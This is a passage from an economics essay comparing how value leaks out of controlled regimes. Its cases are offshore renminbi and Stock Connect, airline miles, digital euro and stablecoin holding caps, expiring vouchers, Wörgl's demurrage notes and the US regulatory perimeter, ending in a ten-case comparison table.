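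The type of goods also points to fraud. In genuine records, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Invented figures often break this pattern, which is known as Benford's law. The link with the exchange rate appeared only in product groups whose figures broke the pattern, such as jewellery and electrical equipment. These goods are also hard to price, like those that Javorcik and Narciso linked to tariff evasion.

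### The squeeze of January 2016

On 11 August 2015 the People's Bank lowered its reference rate by almost 2%, and many investors concluded that the renminbi would fall further. They could bet on this in Hong Kong by borrowing renminbi, selling them for dollars and hoping to buy them back for less. Their sales pushed CNH below CNY, and the gap passed 2% in early January 2016.

Chinese state banks then reportedly bought renminbi in Hong Kong and held it, leaving other banks short of it. On 12 January the benchmark interest rate for borrowing renminbi overnight reached 66.8% a year. At that rate, a loan costs about 0.18% a day, so a speculator loses money unless the currency falls faster than that. Later that month the central bank began to require reserves against renminbi that offshore banks kept on the mainland, which left those banks less to lend. The gap narrowed, as Meyer (2016) noted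 in *Spread Reducing between Onshore and Offshore Yuan*.

The squeeze raised the cost of betting against the renminbi, but it also hurt companies in Hong Kong that needed renminbi to pay suppliers. Renminbi deposits there shrank from about 1 trillion yuan at the end of 2014 to about 550 billion two years later, mainly because people no longer expected the currency to rise. The estimated surge in fake trade in December 2015 came while the offshore market was shrinking, which is evidence that the price gap, rather than growth in the value held offshore, drove the leak.

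The authorities have since increased the supply of offshore renminbi. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank, runs a facility that provides renminbi to banks. It doubled the facility to 200 billion yuan in February 2026 and raised it to 500 billion in July, after allocating more than 90% of the 200 billion, according to HKMA's *New Measures to Support the Development of Hong Kong’s Fixed Income* (2026). Banks have lent some of the money to borrowers in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Europe. The larger supply makes a shortage like that of 2016 less likely, but the authorities still control much of it.

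### Stock Connect and its return route

China also gave investors a legal way to put money across the boundary. Stock Connect linked the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges in November 2014 and added Shenzhen in December 2016. Investors use their usual brokers at home but follow the rules of the market where the shares trade, as Invesco's *ETF Connect* explains. A "northbound" investment from Hong Kong works as follows:

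1. An investor in Hong Kong asks her broker for 100,000 yuan of shares in a company that trades in Shanghai.
2. The Hong Kong exchange passes the order to the Shanghai exchange, which finds a seller.
3. The clearing houses of the two markets exchange the payment and the shares.
4. A year later she sells the shares for 110,000 yuan. The order follows the same route, and the money returns to her account in Hong Kong.

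A "northbound" investor never has money in a mainland bank account that she could use to buy a flat in Shanghai. A "southbound" investor's money returns to the mainland, so he can't use it to buy a flat in Vancouver.

The daily quota limits net purchases. The remaining quota is

*daily quota* − *buy orders* + *completed sales*

When the daily quota balance reaches zero, investors can still sell but can't place new buy orders. In May 2018 regulators quadrupled the quotas to 52 billion yuan northbound and 42 billion southbound for each of the two mainland exchanges. If northbound investors buy shares worth 200 billion yuan in a day and sell 190 billion, they use only 10 billion of the combined 104 billion. According to CEIC's *China Shanghai-Hong Kong SAR (China) Stock Connect*, the published figures show the exact balance only when less than 30% of a quota is left.

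China has since built similar links for other assets. Bond Connect began in 2017, and in 2022 Stock Connect added exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single one. In 2023 Swap Connect opened the mainland market for interest rate swaps to foreign investors. In these swaps, one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one, so investors can use them to offset losses on mainland bonds if interest rates rise.

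The table's trading figures come from Caixin's *Foreign Demand for Mainland Stocks Drives Record Stock Connect Volumes* (2026) for northbound shares, Webull for southbound shares, and HKMA for bonds and swaps.

| Scheme | Quota | Average daily trading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound Stock Connect | 52 billion yuan a day for each mainland exchange | nearly 390 billion yuan |
| Southbound Stock Connect | 42 billion yuan a day for each mainland exchange | HK$123.1 billion |
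| Northbound Bond Connect | none | 49 billion yuan |
| Swap Connect | 45 billion yuan a day | about 30 billion yuan |

Swap Connect traded only about 3 billion yuan a day when it opened, and its original quota was 20 billion. The Standard's *China plans to add two onshore interest-rate derivatives for Swap Connect* describes plans for two more products by 2028. Foreign investors now use the Connect links for most of their mainland business. At the end of 2025, they held about 2.6 trillion yuan of mainland shares through Stock Connect, 71% of their total, according to HKEX's *Market Turnover*. Bond Connect accounts for over 64% of foreign trading in the mainland's main bond market.

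In July 2026 regulators announced that the annual quota for southbound bond investment would rise from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan (Yue, *Response to media regarding the new measures*). Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, told RTHK (2026) that investors had used the old quota "very, very nicely", but *China bond quota boost lacks punch and precision*, a commentary on the Philippine bank Metrobank's website, found no hard evidence that they had exhausted it. If they hadn't, raising the quota will change little by itself.

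### What the return route controls

Under ordinary capital controls, an official has to judge why somebody is sending money abroad, because the owner can use it for something else once it has left. A company might, for example, claim to be paying for imports that don't exist. Under Connect, the official doesn't need to know the investor's reasons, because the money can only buy approved securities or come back. The investor gets the gains and losses on a foreign asset but can't move the money elsewhere.

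Large sums can therefore leave the mainland without becoming freely convertible. Mainland investors had put a net 5.1 trillion into Hong Kong securities by the end of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, the capital inflow of the Hong Kong stock connect* (2026). The report gives the amount in yuan, but its trading figures match Webull's figures in Hong Kong dollars. If the total is also in Hong Kong dollars, it comes to about $650 billion. That money stays within the scheme at least until investors sell.

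Share prices suggest that the return route works. Many Chinese companies have shares listed in both Hong Kong and mainland China, and the mainland shares have usually cost more. The gap can last because Connect does not let traders move shares between the exchanges, so they cannot profit by buying shares in Hong Kong and selling them in Shanghai.

Stock Connect controls only the money that moves through it. After it opened, companies borrowed renminbi in Hong Kong and swapped them into dollars to get cheaper funding, according to Euromoney's *Hong Kong-Shanghai Stock Connect enables CNH funding arbitrage*. The exchanges also need to know who is trading, and in July 2026 Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen agreed to share more information about firms that trade northbound for their own profit (Jakubowski, 2026, *HKEX signs Stock Connect agreements with Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges*).

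### Money that leaves by other routes

Trade still offers a way around the capital controls. A company can truck goods to Hong Kong, bring the payment into China, earn a higher interest rate on it, and later send money out to buy the goods back. *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues, found evidence in mainland and Hong Kong trade records that companies probably do this. Goods that China exports and then buys back make up about 8% of its imports, according to HKU Business School's *Carry trade by Trucks*. Not all of this trade is suspicious, since companies may also buy goods back for tax reasons or after processing abroad.

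Investors also use unlicensed brokers. On 22 May 2026, the China Securities Regulatory Commission began a crackdown on illegal cross-border securities business, according to The Standard's *Stock Connect trades robust amid CSRCs cross border crackdown*. Southbound Stock Connect had been open for more than 11 years by then, but it offers only securities that trade in Hong Kong. A foreign broker can also offer American shares and leave the sale proceeds abroad. The legal route therefore removes only some of the reasons to use an illegal one.

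China Daily's *Wealth mgmt scheme to up investment* (2026) predicts that the new rules will send more investors to Stock Connect and other approved channels. Average southbound trading was only about 2% higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but the crackdown began less than six weeks before the end of June.

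## Airline miles, balance caps and expiring money

Stock Connect limits what investors can do with money after it crosses a boundary. Airlines similarly let members exchange frequent-flyer miles only for flights and other rewards the airline offers. Some people sell miles for cash anyway, but the large US airlines have run these programmes since the 1980s without losing control of them. Governments and central banks have tried other ways to contain a special currency, such as capping how much a person can hold, making it expire, or charging people for keeping it.

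### How airlines sell miles

Airlines give miles to their passengers and also sell miles to banks. Suppose a woman in Atlanta spends $1,000 on a Delta credit card and earns 1,000 miles. The bank that issues the card buys those miles from Delta for, say, 1.3 cents each, or $13. It recovers the money from the fees it charges shops and from its cardholders' interest and annual fees. Delta keeps the $13 even if she never uses the miles. If she saves up 30,000 miles and books a seat that would have cost $360, each mile buys her 1.2 cents' worth of travel. The seat may cost Delta much less than $360, particularly if it would otherwise have been empty.

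According to Delta Air Lines' *Revenue Recognition*, a note to its accounts, agreements of this kind brought in $6.9 billion in cash in 2023, $7.4 billion in 2024 and $8.0 billion in 2025. Nearly all of it came from the partnership with American Express, which paid over $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier (Delta Air Lines, 2026).

The programmes' value became public in 2020, when the pandemic emptied planes and airlines needed cash. United borrowed $6.8 billion against its MileagePlus programme. It told lenders that the programme had earned about $1.8 billion in 2019, before interest, tax and depreciation, and was worth 12 times that, or about $22 billion. At the time, the stock market valued all of United at roughly half as much. Delta borrowed $9 billion against SkyMiles, which was reportedly valued at about $26 billion.

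These valuations came from companies that wanted to borrow, and were calculated as if a programme could exist without its airline. Miles would be worth little if United stopped flying. In both cases the loan was only about a third of the valuation, which left lenders plenty of room for error.

### Why few miles escape

An airline has more control over its miles than most governments have over their currencies. It keeps the official record of who owns them and is the main place to spend them. It forbids members to sell miles, and can cancel the ticket or close the account of anyone who does. It can also change the price of a reward at any time. Delta stopped publishing a price list for its award flights in 2015.

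An invented example shows how these powers work against a mileage broker, who buys miles from members and sells the flights to strangers. The broker pays a member $1,300 for 100,000 miles, uses them to book a business-class seat that normally costs $4,000, and sells it for $2,500. If the passenger flies, the broker makes $1,200. If the airline cancels the ticket, the broker refunds the passenger and loses the $1,300. He breaks even when the airline cancels 48% of his bookings, because

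0.52 × $1,200 = 0.48 × $1,300

Few inspectors catch nearly half of what they look for, but the airline can also raise the price of the seat to 180,000 miles. The broker then pays $2,340 for the miles and makes only $160 on a successful sale, so he loses money if the airline cancels more than about 6% of his bookings. In the break-even model, the airline has narrowed the wedge and no longer needs a high expected penalty. The higher price also hurts honest members, because their miles now buy less.

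The airline can also narrow its search for accounts that brokers use. A mile spent on an economy seat is worth about 1.2 cents, so a broker who pays 1.3 cents a mile can't profit from one. Brokers therefore concentrate on expensive seats, and an account that books business class for a series of unrelated passengers stands out.

Airlines had less control when awards came on paper. In the 1980s, brokers bought award certificates from members and resold them, and an airline could not easily trace how a certificate had changed hands. TWA sued one of these brokers, American Coupon Exchange. Electronic accounts have made the trade harder, although brokers still operate. Airlines don't regularly report how many miles pass through brokers, so the main reasons to think the leak is modest are the airlines' powers and the banks' willingness to keep buying miles.

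Thieves get around the rules by taking over a member's account. In late 2014, people with passwords stolen elsewhere broke into accounts at American and United, and American notified about 10,000 customers. The thief has to redeem the miles before the owner notices. The airline can also restore the balance by correcting its own records, a remedy that doesn't exist for stolen cash.

Value can also cross the boundary in the other direction. Around 2010, some Americans used reward cards to buy $1 coins from the US Mint, which sold them at face value and paid for delivery. They deposited the coins at the bank, used the money to pay off the card and kept the miles. A person who bought $10,000 of coins got 10,000 miles for little more effort than carrying them to the bank. The Mint stopped accepting credit cards for the coins in 2011.

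Transferable bank points let customers move value into an airline's program with the airline's permission. American Express, for example, issues Membership Rewards points, which a customer can turn into miles at several airlines but usually can't turn back. The customer can also spend the points on other things, sometimes including a credit on the card bill. If the bank credits 0.6 cents for a point, a customer has no reason to exchange it for a mile worth only 0.5 cents. Bank points thus make it costlier for an airline to cut the value of its miles, because it may sell fewer of them to the bank. Members who already hold miles usually can't switch to these other uses.

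### Northwest v. Ginsberg

Members have little legal protection if an airline uses its powers against them. S. Binyomin Ginsberg held Platinum Elite status in Northwest's WorldPerks programme until the airline removed him in 2008 for "abuse". The programme's terms gave Northwest sole discretion over what counted as abuse. Ginsberg said the accusation was a pretext for saving money.

He sued for breach of contract, misrepresentation, and breach of the duty of good faith that many American states read into every contract. Midpage's *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014) reports that the trial court dismissed the contract claim because of the discretion clause and the other claims because of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That act stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Ginsberg appealed only the good-faith claim and won in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals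 court.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in April 2014. It held that the act blocks a good-faith claim that would add to what the parties had agreed. Nemsick's *U.S. Supreme Court Unanimously Reverses Ninth Circuit In Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* explains that if a state does not let companies contract out of the duty of good faith, the duty comes from the state rather than the contract, so it counts as state regulation.

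After the ruling, a member can still sue to make an airline follow the terms of its programme (Mann, 2014, *Justices hold good faith and fair dealing claim about frequent-flyer program preempted*). If the terms promise a seat for 30,000 miles and the airline refuses it, the member has a case. But airlines write the terms, and a clause like Northwest's leaves little to enforce. Justice Alito's opinion also noted that dissatisfied customers can choose another programme and that the Department of Transportation can investigate unfair practices.

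This keeps the expected penalty for members high and makes penalties easy for the airline to impose. A customs service usually has to justify a seizure if the importer challenges it, but an airline with a well-drafted clause can close an account on suspicion, even if the member has done nothing wrong.

### Convertible for the airline

An airline sells billions of dollars' worth of miles each year, so it is misleading to call them a closed currency. American Express pays Delta for miles in dollars, which Delta can spend on fuel or wages. The airline can therefore turn miles into money, but the people who earn them mostly cannot. East Germany's Forum cheques worked similarly. The state received West German marks from its citizens and gave them cheques that they could not change back.

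Sales to banks aren't leakage, though the objection is right about who gains. The sales pass through a gateway, where Delta sets the price and counts every mile. They also give Delta a reason to guard the boundary. If members could freely sell their miles for 1 cent each, a bank might buy from them instead of paying Delta 1.3 cents. The rule against resale therefore protects Delta's largest customer relationship as well as its ticket sales.

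Borrowing against the programmes has placed some limits on the airlines. According to Delta Air Lines, its loan agreements restrict changes to SkyMiles that would materially weaken its ability to repay, and they cap sales of prepaid miles at $550 million. The cap limits how much cash Delta can raise now by selling miles that its partners would otherwise buy in later years. Lenders negotiated limits on the airline's discretion that Ginsberg could not obtain in court. But these limits protect the loan, so Delta can still raise the price of a seat in miles if that doesn't put repayment at risk.

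Delta's sales of miles rose 16% between 2023 and 2025 with no obvious loss of control. This is weak evidence against the argument from size, because nobody outside the airline can see how many miles brokers traded in those years. But it suggests that an issuer can let a currency grow considerably if it controls both the accounts and most of what the currency buys.

### Caps on digital euros

Central banks planning digital currencies worry that too much money will move into them. The European Central Bank (ECB) is preparing a digital euro, an electronic form of cash that people would hold through banks and payment firms. It would be safer than a large bank deposit because the central bank can't run out of euros. If savers moved too much into it, banks would lose a cheap source of funds and might lend less. The ECB therefore wants to limit how much each person can hold, so that people use digital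 euros for payments and keep their savings elsewhere.

A cap on balances doesn't have to limit payments. Suppose the cap on digital euro holdings is €3,000 and Anna holds €2,900. Her sister sends her €500. Under the planned design, €100 stays in Anna's digital euro account and €400 moves automatically to her bank account. If she later pays €5,000 for a used car, whatever her digital euros don't cover can come from her bank account.

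European lawmakers asked the ECB to estimate the effect of capping digital euro holdings at up to €3,000. With a €3,000 cap, savers could withdraw up to €699 billion from banks, or 8.2% of retail sight deposits (money that customers can withdraw at any time), according to The Business Times' *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free*. That equals 233 million people each moving the full €3,000. In the ECB's ordinary scenario, in which people use only part of their allowance, the outflow was just over €100 billion, bbc.bm reported. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics put the possible outflow at €739 billion in its study *Effects of a digital euro on financial stability and consumer welfare*.

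The two high estimates are close, even though banks paid for the second study through their trade association and had reason to stress the danger. The ECB and Copenhagen Economics disagree mainly about how likely such an outflow is and how much harm it would do. The ECB concluded that holding limits would keep outflows at a safe level. Copenhagen Economics warned that smaller banks would be particularly exposed and that lending could fall.

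The obvious way around a balance cap is to split the money. The digital euro's cap would apply to each person, so opening a second account at another bank should not help if the system checks the total. Relatives could still share the money, and two parents and two adult children could hold €12,000 between them. But a saver who wanted to protect €100,000 would have to split it among 34 people, and any of the others could refuse to give it back. It would be easier to buy government bonds, withdraw banknotes or open an insured account at a stronger bank, so the cap can limit the size of the digital euro without stopping frightened savers from leaving a weak bank.

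The European Parliament's plan is stricter for businesses, which could hold the digital euros they collect for up to 24 hours before having to move them to a bank. This would stop a saver from splitting money among several companies and keeping €3,000 in each.

The cap still had no legal force in late 2026. In July, the Parliament voted by 416 to 169 to open negotiations with national governments, according to The Brussels Times' *Digital euro gains momentum as MEPs approve privacy-focused currency talks*. A round of talks in November ended without agreement. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026) lists payment costs and access for people under sanctions among the open questions. *Digitaler Euro im Eiltempo* notes that the amount of the cap was also undecided, so €3,000 is a figure under discussion. The ECB plans a pilot from the second half of 2027 and hopes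 to be ready to first issue the digital euro in 2029.

### Britain's switch to a cap on each coin

In November 2025 the Bank of England proposed similar limits on stablecoins. Individuals would be allowed to hold up to £20,000 of any one widely used sterling stablecoin, and most businesses up to £10 million. The Bank shared the ECB's concern because British households and companies depend heavily on bank loans. In June 2026 it replaced both proposed limits with a temporary cap of £40 billion on the total issue of each coin.

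The Bank of England's *Sterling-denominated systemic stablecoins* explains why. A company that issues a coin may not know who holds it, because holders can pass coins to one another without going through the issuer. Enforcing a personal limit would have required special software, close coordination between firms or a new system of digital identity, which raised privacy concerns. Respondents called this too expensive for a temporary rule. According to the Bank's summary of their comments, some also warned that the rule could push companies to issue coins in other currencies.

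The central bank also considered limiting the size of transactions but rejected the idea because people could make repeated transactions. With a £1,000 limit, for example, a saver could move £50,000 in 50 transfers, which a computer could make in seconds.

The new cap of £40 billion per coin is easier to enforce because an issuer knows how many coins it has created. The cap equals the holdings of 2 million people at the old personal limit of £20,000. But it doesn't stop one person from holding £5 million, and because it applies to each coin separately, three coins could reach a total of £120 billion. The old limit also applied per coin, so a saver could have held £20,000 in each of several coins.

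A cap on supply can also push up the price. If people want £45 billion of a coin and the issuer can create only £40 billion, some buyers may pay £1.02 for a coin worth £1. The extra 2% would resemble a black-market premium, although the trade would be legal. The Bank of England considers this risk manageable because only a large and sustained inflow would push the price above £1. It expects to finalise the rules by the end of 2026 and to loosen the cap once it has seen how banks adapt.

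Issuers are also barred from paying interest on these stablecoins, but they may reward customers for using them. When Regulation Q capped the interest American banks could pay, they gave savers toasters instead. A stablecoin issuer could offer cashback on purchases, and the Bank of England will have to judge when such rewards have become rewards for holding the coins.

A limit on what each person holds can be enforced only if someone can tell which accounts belong to whom. The digital euro's cap looks more practical than the British one because a single institution would issue the currency and could check each person's total. Airlines can do the same with their miles.

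### Vouchers with an end date

Governments that want people to spend money quickly sometimes give them vouchers that expire. Expiry also stops a balance from building up. The best evidence on the effect of expiry comes from a randomised experiment in France in 2022, described in *Five Facts about MPCs*. The economists Johannes Boehm, Etienne Fize and Xavier Jaravel gave households prepaid cards worth €300 and measured how much more they spent over the next month than households without a card.

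| Type of card | Extra spending in a month | Share of the €300 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | €69 | 23% |
| Remaining balance shrank by 10% a week | €105 | 35% |
| Remaining balance expired after three weeks | €183 | 61% |

The expiry date raised extra spending by €114, a large effect, but €117 of the card's value still did not lead to extra spending. Households could use the card for groceries they would have bought anyway and leave their own money in the bank. A family that normally spends €100 a week on food could use up the whole card in three weeks without changing what it buys.

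Households usually get around an expiry date by spending the voucher on things they would have bought anyway and saving their own money for later. This is hard to prevent because the rules allow every purchase, and the government doesn't control when people spend the rest of their money. It also costs the household almost nothing, so the size of the voucher hardly matters as long as it is smaller than normal spending.

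Earlier schemes had smaller effects. In 1999 Japan gave families coupons worth 20,000 yen for each child, valid for six months in their own municipality. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Satoshi Shimizutani and Masahiro Hori estimated that families increased their spending on goods such as clothes by only 10% to 20% of the coupons' value. Taiwan gave every resident vouchers worth 3,600 Taiwan dollars in 2009, and Kamhon Kan and colleagues estimated that spending rose by about a quarter of the vouchers' value. Both schemes' vouchers lasted for months, which gave families more time to use them on things they would have bought anyway.

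A voucher works better if people have to add their own money. In 2020, the Chinese city of Hangzhou issued digital coupons that expired within days and took a fixed sum off purchases above a minimum size. To use a coupon worth 10 yuan off a purchase of 40, a customer has to spend 30 yuan of her own. Qiao Liu and colleagues estimated that each yuan of subsidy led to between 3.4 and 5.8 yuan of extra spending. But the estimate covers a short period, and some people may have brought forward meals or purchases they had planned for later.

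People who don't want to shop can also sell a voucher. When South Korea issued consumption coupons in 2025, some recipients offered them online for less than their face value, and the government threatened penalties. A recipient who sells a 100,000-won coupon for 90,000 won gives up 10% of its value to get money that doesn't expire. The buyer gets a discount on routine shopping by using the coupon before the deadline. Issuers can make such sales harder by tying the coupon to a named person's bank card, which again depends on control of the accounts.

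### Wörgl's shrinking money

Demurrage works more gradually than an expiry date, because the holder pays a regular charge to keep the money valid. The best-known case is Wörgl, an Austrian town of about 4,000 people that was short of tax revenue and had high unemployment during the Depression. In July 1932, its mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, began paying part of the wages for public works in notes issued by the town. Each month, the holder had to buy a stamp worth 1% of a note's face value and stick it on the note.

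A person who kept a 10-schilling note for a year paid 1.20 schillings in stamps. She could avoid the charge by spending the note or paying her taxes with it before the next stamp was due, or she could exchange it for ordinary schillings for a 2% fee. Anyone who expected to keep a note for more than two months was better off exchanging it, because ordinary schillings didn't need stamps.

People usually avoid demurrage by moving their savings out of the regime, which hardly defeats the charge's purpose. It deliberately makes holding money inside the regime cost 12% a year more than holding it outside, so the notes that remain are used mainly for payments. Demurrage and the digital euro's cap both discourage saving in a currency, but the cap does so only above a fixed amount.

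During the experiment, the town repaired streets and built other public works, and residents paid off tax arrears. Supporters say that unemployment fell in Wörgl while it rose in the rest of Austria, and that the notes changed hands far faster than ordinary money. Some of this is plausible, because people had a reason to spend the notes quickly and the tax office was a convenient place to do it. In the French experiment, too, households spent more from a card with a shrinking balance than from an ordinary one, although the charge on that card, 10% a week, was many times higher than Wörgl's.

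The evidence doesn't show that the stamps caused the recovery. The town introduced the notes alongside a public works programme, so the spending might have created the new jobs even without the monthly stamp charge. On average, only about 5,000 to 6,000 schillings' worth of notes circulated, or less than 1.50 schillings per resident. Figures on how fast the notes changed hands are partly guesswork, because the town could count notes returned to its office but not purchases in shops. Nobody compared Wörgl with a similar town that issued notes without stamps.

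The experiment also ended too early to show what happens as such a currency grows. Neighbouring Kirchbichl adopted similar notes and other towns took an interest. The Austrian central bank objected that it alone had the right to issue money. To the bank, the notes were themselves a leak from the national currency, and the authorities stopped the scheme in September 1933, while the sums were still tiny.

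The Chiemgauer, a modern successor that began as a school project in Bavaria in 2003, has lasted longer. This regional currency also loses value unless holders pay a regular charge, and businesses pay a 5% fee to change it into euros. It has stayed small for more than twenty years. Users can save in euros without the regular charge, so they have little reason to hold more Chiemgauer than they plan to spend.

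## How leakage is measured and what the cases have in common

People who leave a regime without permission usually try to avoid being recorded, so researchers often compare two records that should match and attribute part of the difference to leakage. Mirror statistics for smuggled goods and Zucman's estimates of hidden wealth both use this method. Researchers can count legal departures directly from records such as the assets that money market funds published and the dollar deposits that London banks reported to the Bank of England. The best figures therefore cover leaks that the authorities tolerated, which may differ from those they tried to stop.

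Even a direct count depends on where the regulatory boundary lies. Suppose supervised banks hold $70 billion and unsupervised lenders hold $30 billion. Parliament then extends supervision to lenders holding $10 billion of that $30 billion. The share outside supervision falls from 30% to 20%, although no loans have moved. The legal boundary can also be unclear. Di Lucido and Tabor (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, call the perimeter around American banking "ill-defined and often misunderstood".

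### Forty years of American finance

*A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022), a study by Federal Reserve economists, uses quarterly data from 1980 to 2020 to measure the share of assets outside the regulatory boundary. It classifies each type of financial institution by its regulator. Some institutions answer to a federal banking agency, and others to another body that supervises their financial soundness, such as the SEC or a state insurance regulator. The study counts the rest, including pension funds and finance companies (which lend without taking deposits), as unregulated because they have no such supervisor.

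The assets of American financial institutions grew from just under 200% of annual output in 1980 to almost 500% in 2008, and the ratio then stayed roughly level until the pandemic. The unregulated share of those assets stayed near 35% until the late 1990s and then fell to about 25%. If growth always caused leakage, that share should have risen. Unregulated assets did grow, from about 70% of annual output in 1980 to $28.2 trillion in mid-2020, which was about 130% of annual output just before the pandemic.

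The falling share is weaker evidence against the argument from size than it first appears. Some of the fall comes from reclassification. When vehicles that issue securities backed by loans became subject to a new rule in December 2016, the study moved them from the unregulated group to the regulated one. Pension funds probably matter more. A rough calculation from the study's rounded figures suggests that they held about a third of all financial assets in the early 1980s and less than a fifth in 2020. That drop is larger than the whole fall in the unregulated share, so the share held by other unregulated institutions may have grown.

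The result also depends on which perimeter one tests. Money market funds count as regulated here because the SEC supervises them, although savers used them to escape Regulation Q. The Financial Stability Board's worldwide total for nonbanks includes them, along with insurers and pension funds. If the perimeter is banking supervision, much of American finance moved outside it. Banks and other deposit-takers held about two-thirds of regulated assets in the early 1980s and about one-third by the early 2000s. Their share of all financial assets therefore fell from roughly 43% to about a quarter.

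The data have no separate figures for hedge funds or private equity firms, and they exclude entities abroad. Arseneau and colleagues cite estimates that put the missing funds at 12.2% of annual output, or about $2.4 trillion. Adding that sum would raise the unregulated share in mid-2020 from 26% to 28%, still well below 35%. They give no estimate for entities abroad, so their figures can't show a leak like the Eurodollar market.

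Shorter swings give some support to the argument from size. After removing the long-run trends, Arseneau and colleagues compared the unregulated share with the amount of credit in the economy. Over the first twenty years the correlation was −0.67, so the unregulated share tended to be low when credit was high. Over the last twenty it was 0.40, and in the boom before 2008 unregulated institutions supplied more of the credit than the trend implied. The researchers make no claim about causes, and two booms are a small sample, but they show that rapid growth can occur with or without leakage. One difference may have been that American regulators exempted conduits from most capital requirements in 2004.

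### How much activity moves when a rule tightens

A regulator considering a stricter rule needs to know how much activity will move in response. Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, call this response a leakage elasticity. It measures how much an activity the regulator can't control changes when a rule on another activity becomes stricter.

They apply the idea to American mortgages, about half of which come from nonbank lenders. Using earlier estimates by Buchak and colleagues, they calculate that raising banks' required capital by one percentage point of assets cuts bank mortgage lending by 5.36% and raises nonbank mortgage lending by 3.99%. In a $100 billion market, banks would lend $2.68 billion less and nonbanks about $2 billion more, so nonbanks would replace about three-quarters of the lost lending. Aiyar and colleagues found that foreign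 branches replaced a third of the cut in British business lending.

Whether the stricter rule still helps depends on how much harm each kind of lending does. Suppose each extra dollar of bank lending imposes 2 cents of expected losses on taxpayers and other outsiders, and the bank doesn't pay for them. The table varies the harm from nonbank lending.

| Harm per extra dollar of nonbank lending | Harm avoided at banks | Harm added at nonbanks | Net benefit |
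|---|---|---|---|
| none | $54 million | none | $54 million |
| 2 cents | $54 million | $40 million | $14 million |
| 3 cents | $54 million | $60 million | −$6 million |

The stricter rule helps as long as a dollar of nonbank lending does less than about 1.34 times (5.36 / 3.99) as much harm as a dollar of bank lending. A regulator could therefore be right to adopt the rule even if leakage cancels three-quarters of its effect on lending.

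This example leaves out the benefit of safer banks. Dávila and Walther include it and find a similar pattern. Stricter capital rules tend to help when the two kinds of lending are equally harmful, but if nonbank lending is 1.5 times as harmful as bank lending, stricter rules tend to do damage unless the existing rules on bank borrowing are much too loose.

Uncontrolled activity can also shrink when a rule tightens. For example, capital rules limit how much a bank borrows per dollar of loans, but they also lead it to make fewer loans. If those loans do harm that nobody charges for, the drop in lending is a reason to make the rule stricter, but if harmful activity grows outside the perimeter, the best rule is looser than it would be without the leak.

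The same reasoning lowers the expected benefit of closing a leak. Suppose a regulator has kept bank rules loose to avoid driving business to nonbanks, and then extends the rules to nonbanks. Some borrowers will return to banks, which are still taking too much risk because their rules are loose. The regulator gains less than the fall in nonbank lending suggests, unless it also tightens the rules on banks.

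These calculations need numbers that are hard to obtain. Nobody directly observes the relative harm of the two kinds of lending, and standard data don't record how much nonbank lenders borrow. Dávila and Walther assume that this borrowing did not respond to bank rules, partly because it showed no clear trend between 2011 and 2017, when those rules became much stricter. A leakage elasticity measures the response to a small change in a rule under current conditions. It doesn't predict whether a larger share would leak if the market doubled. That would require estimates from the same market at several sizes.

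### Ten cases compared

The table below compares ten regimes. The ledger is the record of who owns what, or of what crossed the boundary.

| Regime | What widened the wedge | Fixed cost of bypass | Who controlled the ledger | Exit through another jurisdiction | Authority's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import duties | Higher tax rates | Low for a false invoice, higher for a duty-free zone | Importers, subject to customs checks | Sometimes, as through Hong Kong | More inspection, or equal rates for similar goods | Inspection moved evasion, equal rates reduced it |
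| Regulation Q | Inflation and rising market rates | Yes, but funds spread it over many savers | Banks, then fund managers | Yes for large depositors | Brief reserve rule, then an end to ceilings | The funds outlived the ceilings |
| Eurodollars | American ceilings, reserve rules and tight credit | Close to zero for banks | Banks abroad, with payments through New York | Yes | Central banks discussed joint controls and dropped them | Growth in amount and share |
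| Conduits | Capital rules and the 2004 exemption | Not measured | Sponsoring banks | Not needed | Permission | Losses returned to the banks |
| British ring-fence | Limits on using cheap deposits | Yes, for joining the regime | A few closely supervised banks | Limited | Looser rules and a higher threshold | Deposits stayed, some risk moved |
| Offshore wealth | Secrecy alongside taxes at home | Yes, but banks spread it over many clients | Banks in havens | Yes, until most havens joined | Automatic reports | More wealth, probably less hiding |
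| Hard-currency shops | Shortages and inflation | Low for families, higher for dealers | Nobody for banknotes, the state for bank balances | Not needed | More shops, or a single exchange rate | Foreign money spread, or the special currency ended |
| Shenzhen zone | Lower taxes and duties inside | Not measured | Customs and police | Not needed | Similar rules for the rest of China | The boundary lost its purpose |
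| Offshore renminbi | Expectations about the exchange rate | Yes, a partner in Hong Kong | Banks, or exchanges under Stock Connect | Yes | A squeeze on borrowers and a controlled legal route | False invoices continued, Connect money stayed on its route |
| Airline miles | Valuable seats at low prices in miles | Low for a broker | The airline | No | Higher prices in miles and closed accounts | A modest leak, as far as outsiders can tell |

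In the break-even model, growth alone raises the share that leaks only if part of the bypass cost is fixed, enforcement falls behind the value at stake, or growth widens the wedge. The cases support these conditions to different degrees.

The evidence is strongest for a fixed cost. In the Philippines, products with larger import volumes shifted more to duty-free zones. Large savers were the first to leave Regulation Q deposits, and very rich households owned most of the offshore wealth in the records examined. But these findings concern the size of a product line or a person's savings, and a regime can grow without either getting larger. Brokers, funds and banks also weakened the link between size and leakage by spreading the cost among many customers. Nor does a large leak require a fixed cost, since London banks could start taking dollar deposits with the staff they already had.

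The idea that enforcement falls behind growing value is largely untested. None of these cases has figures comparing the number of inspectors or audits with the value at stake over several decades. Offshore wealth is a counterexample, because enforcement grew faster than the wealth once banks had to report accounts automatically. Elsewhere, officials often chose to relax the rules. Growth may have influenced some of these choices, as in Utah, where thousands of fund shareholders helped defeat a bill against money market funds.

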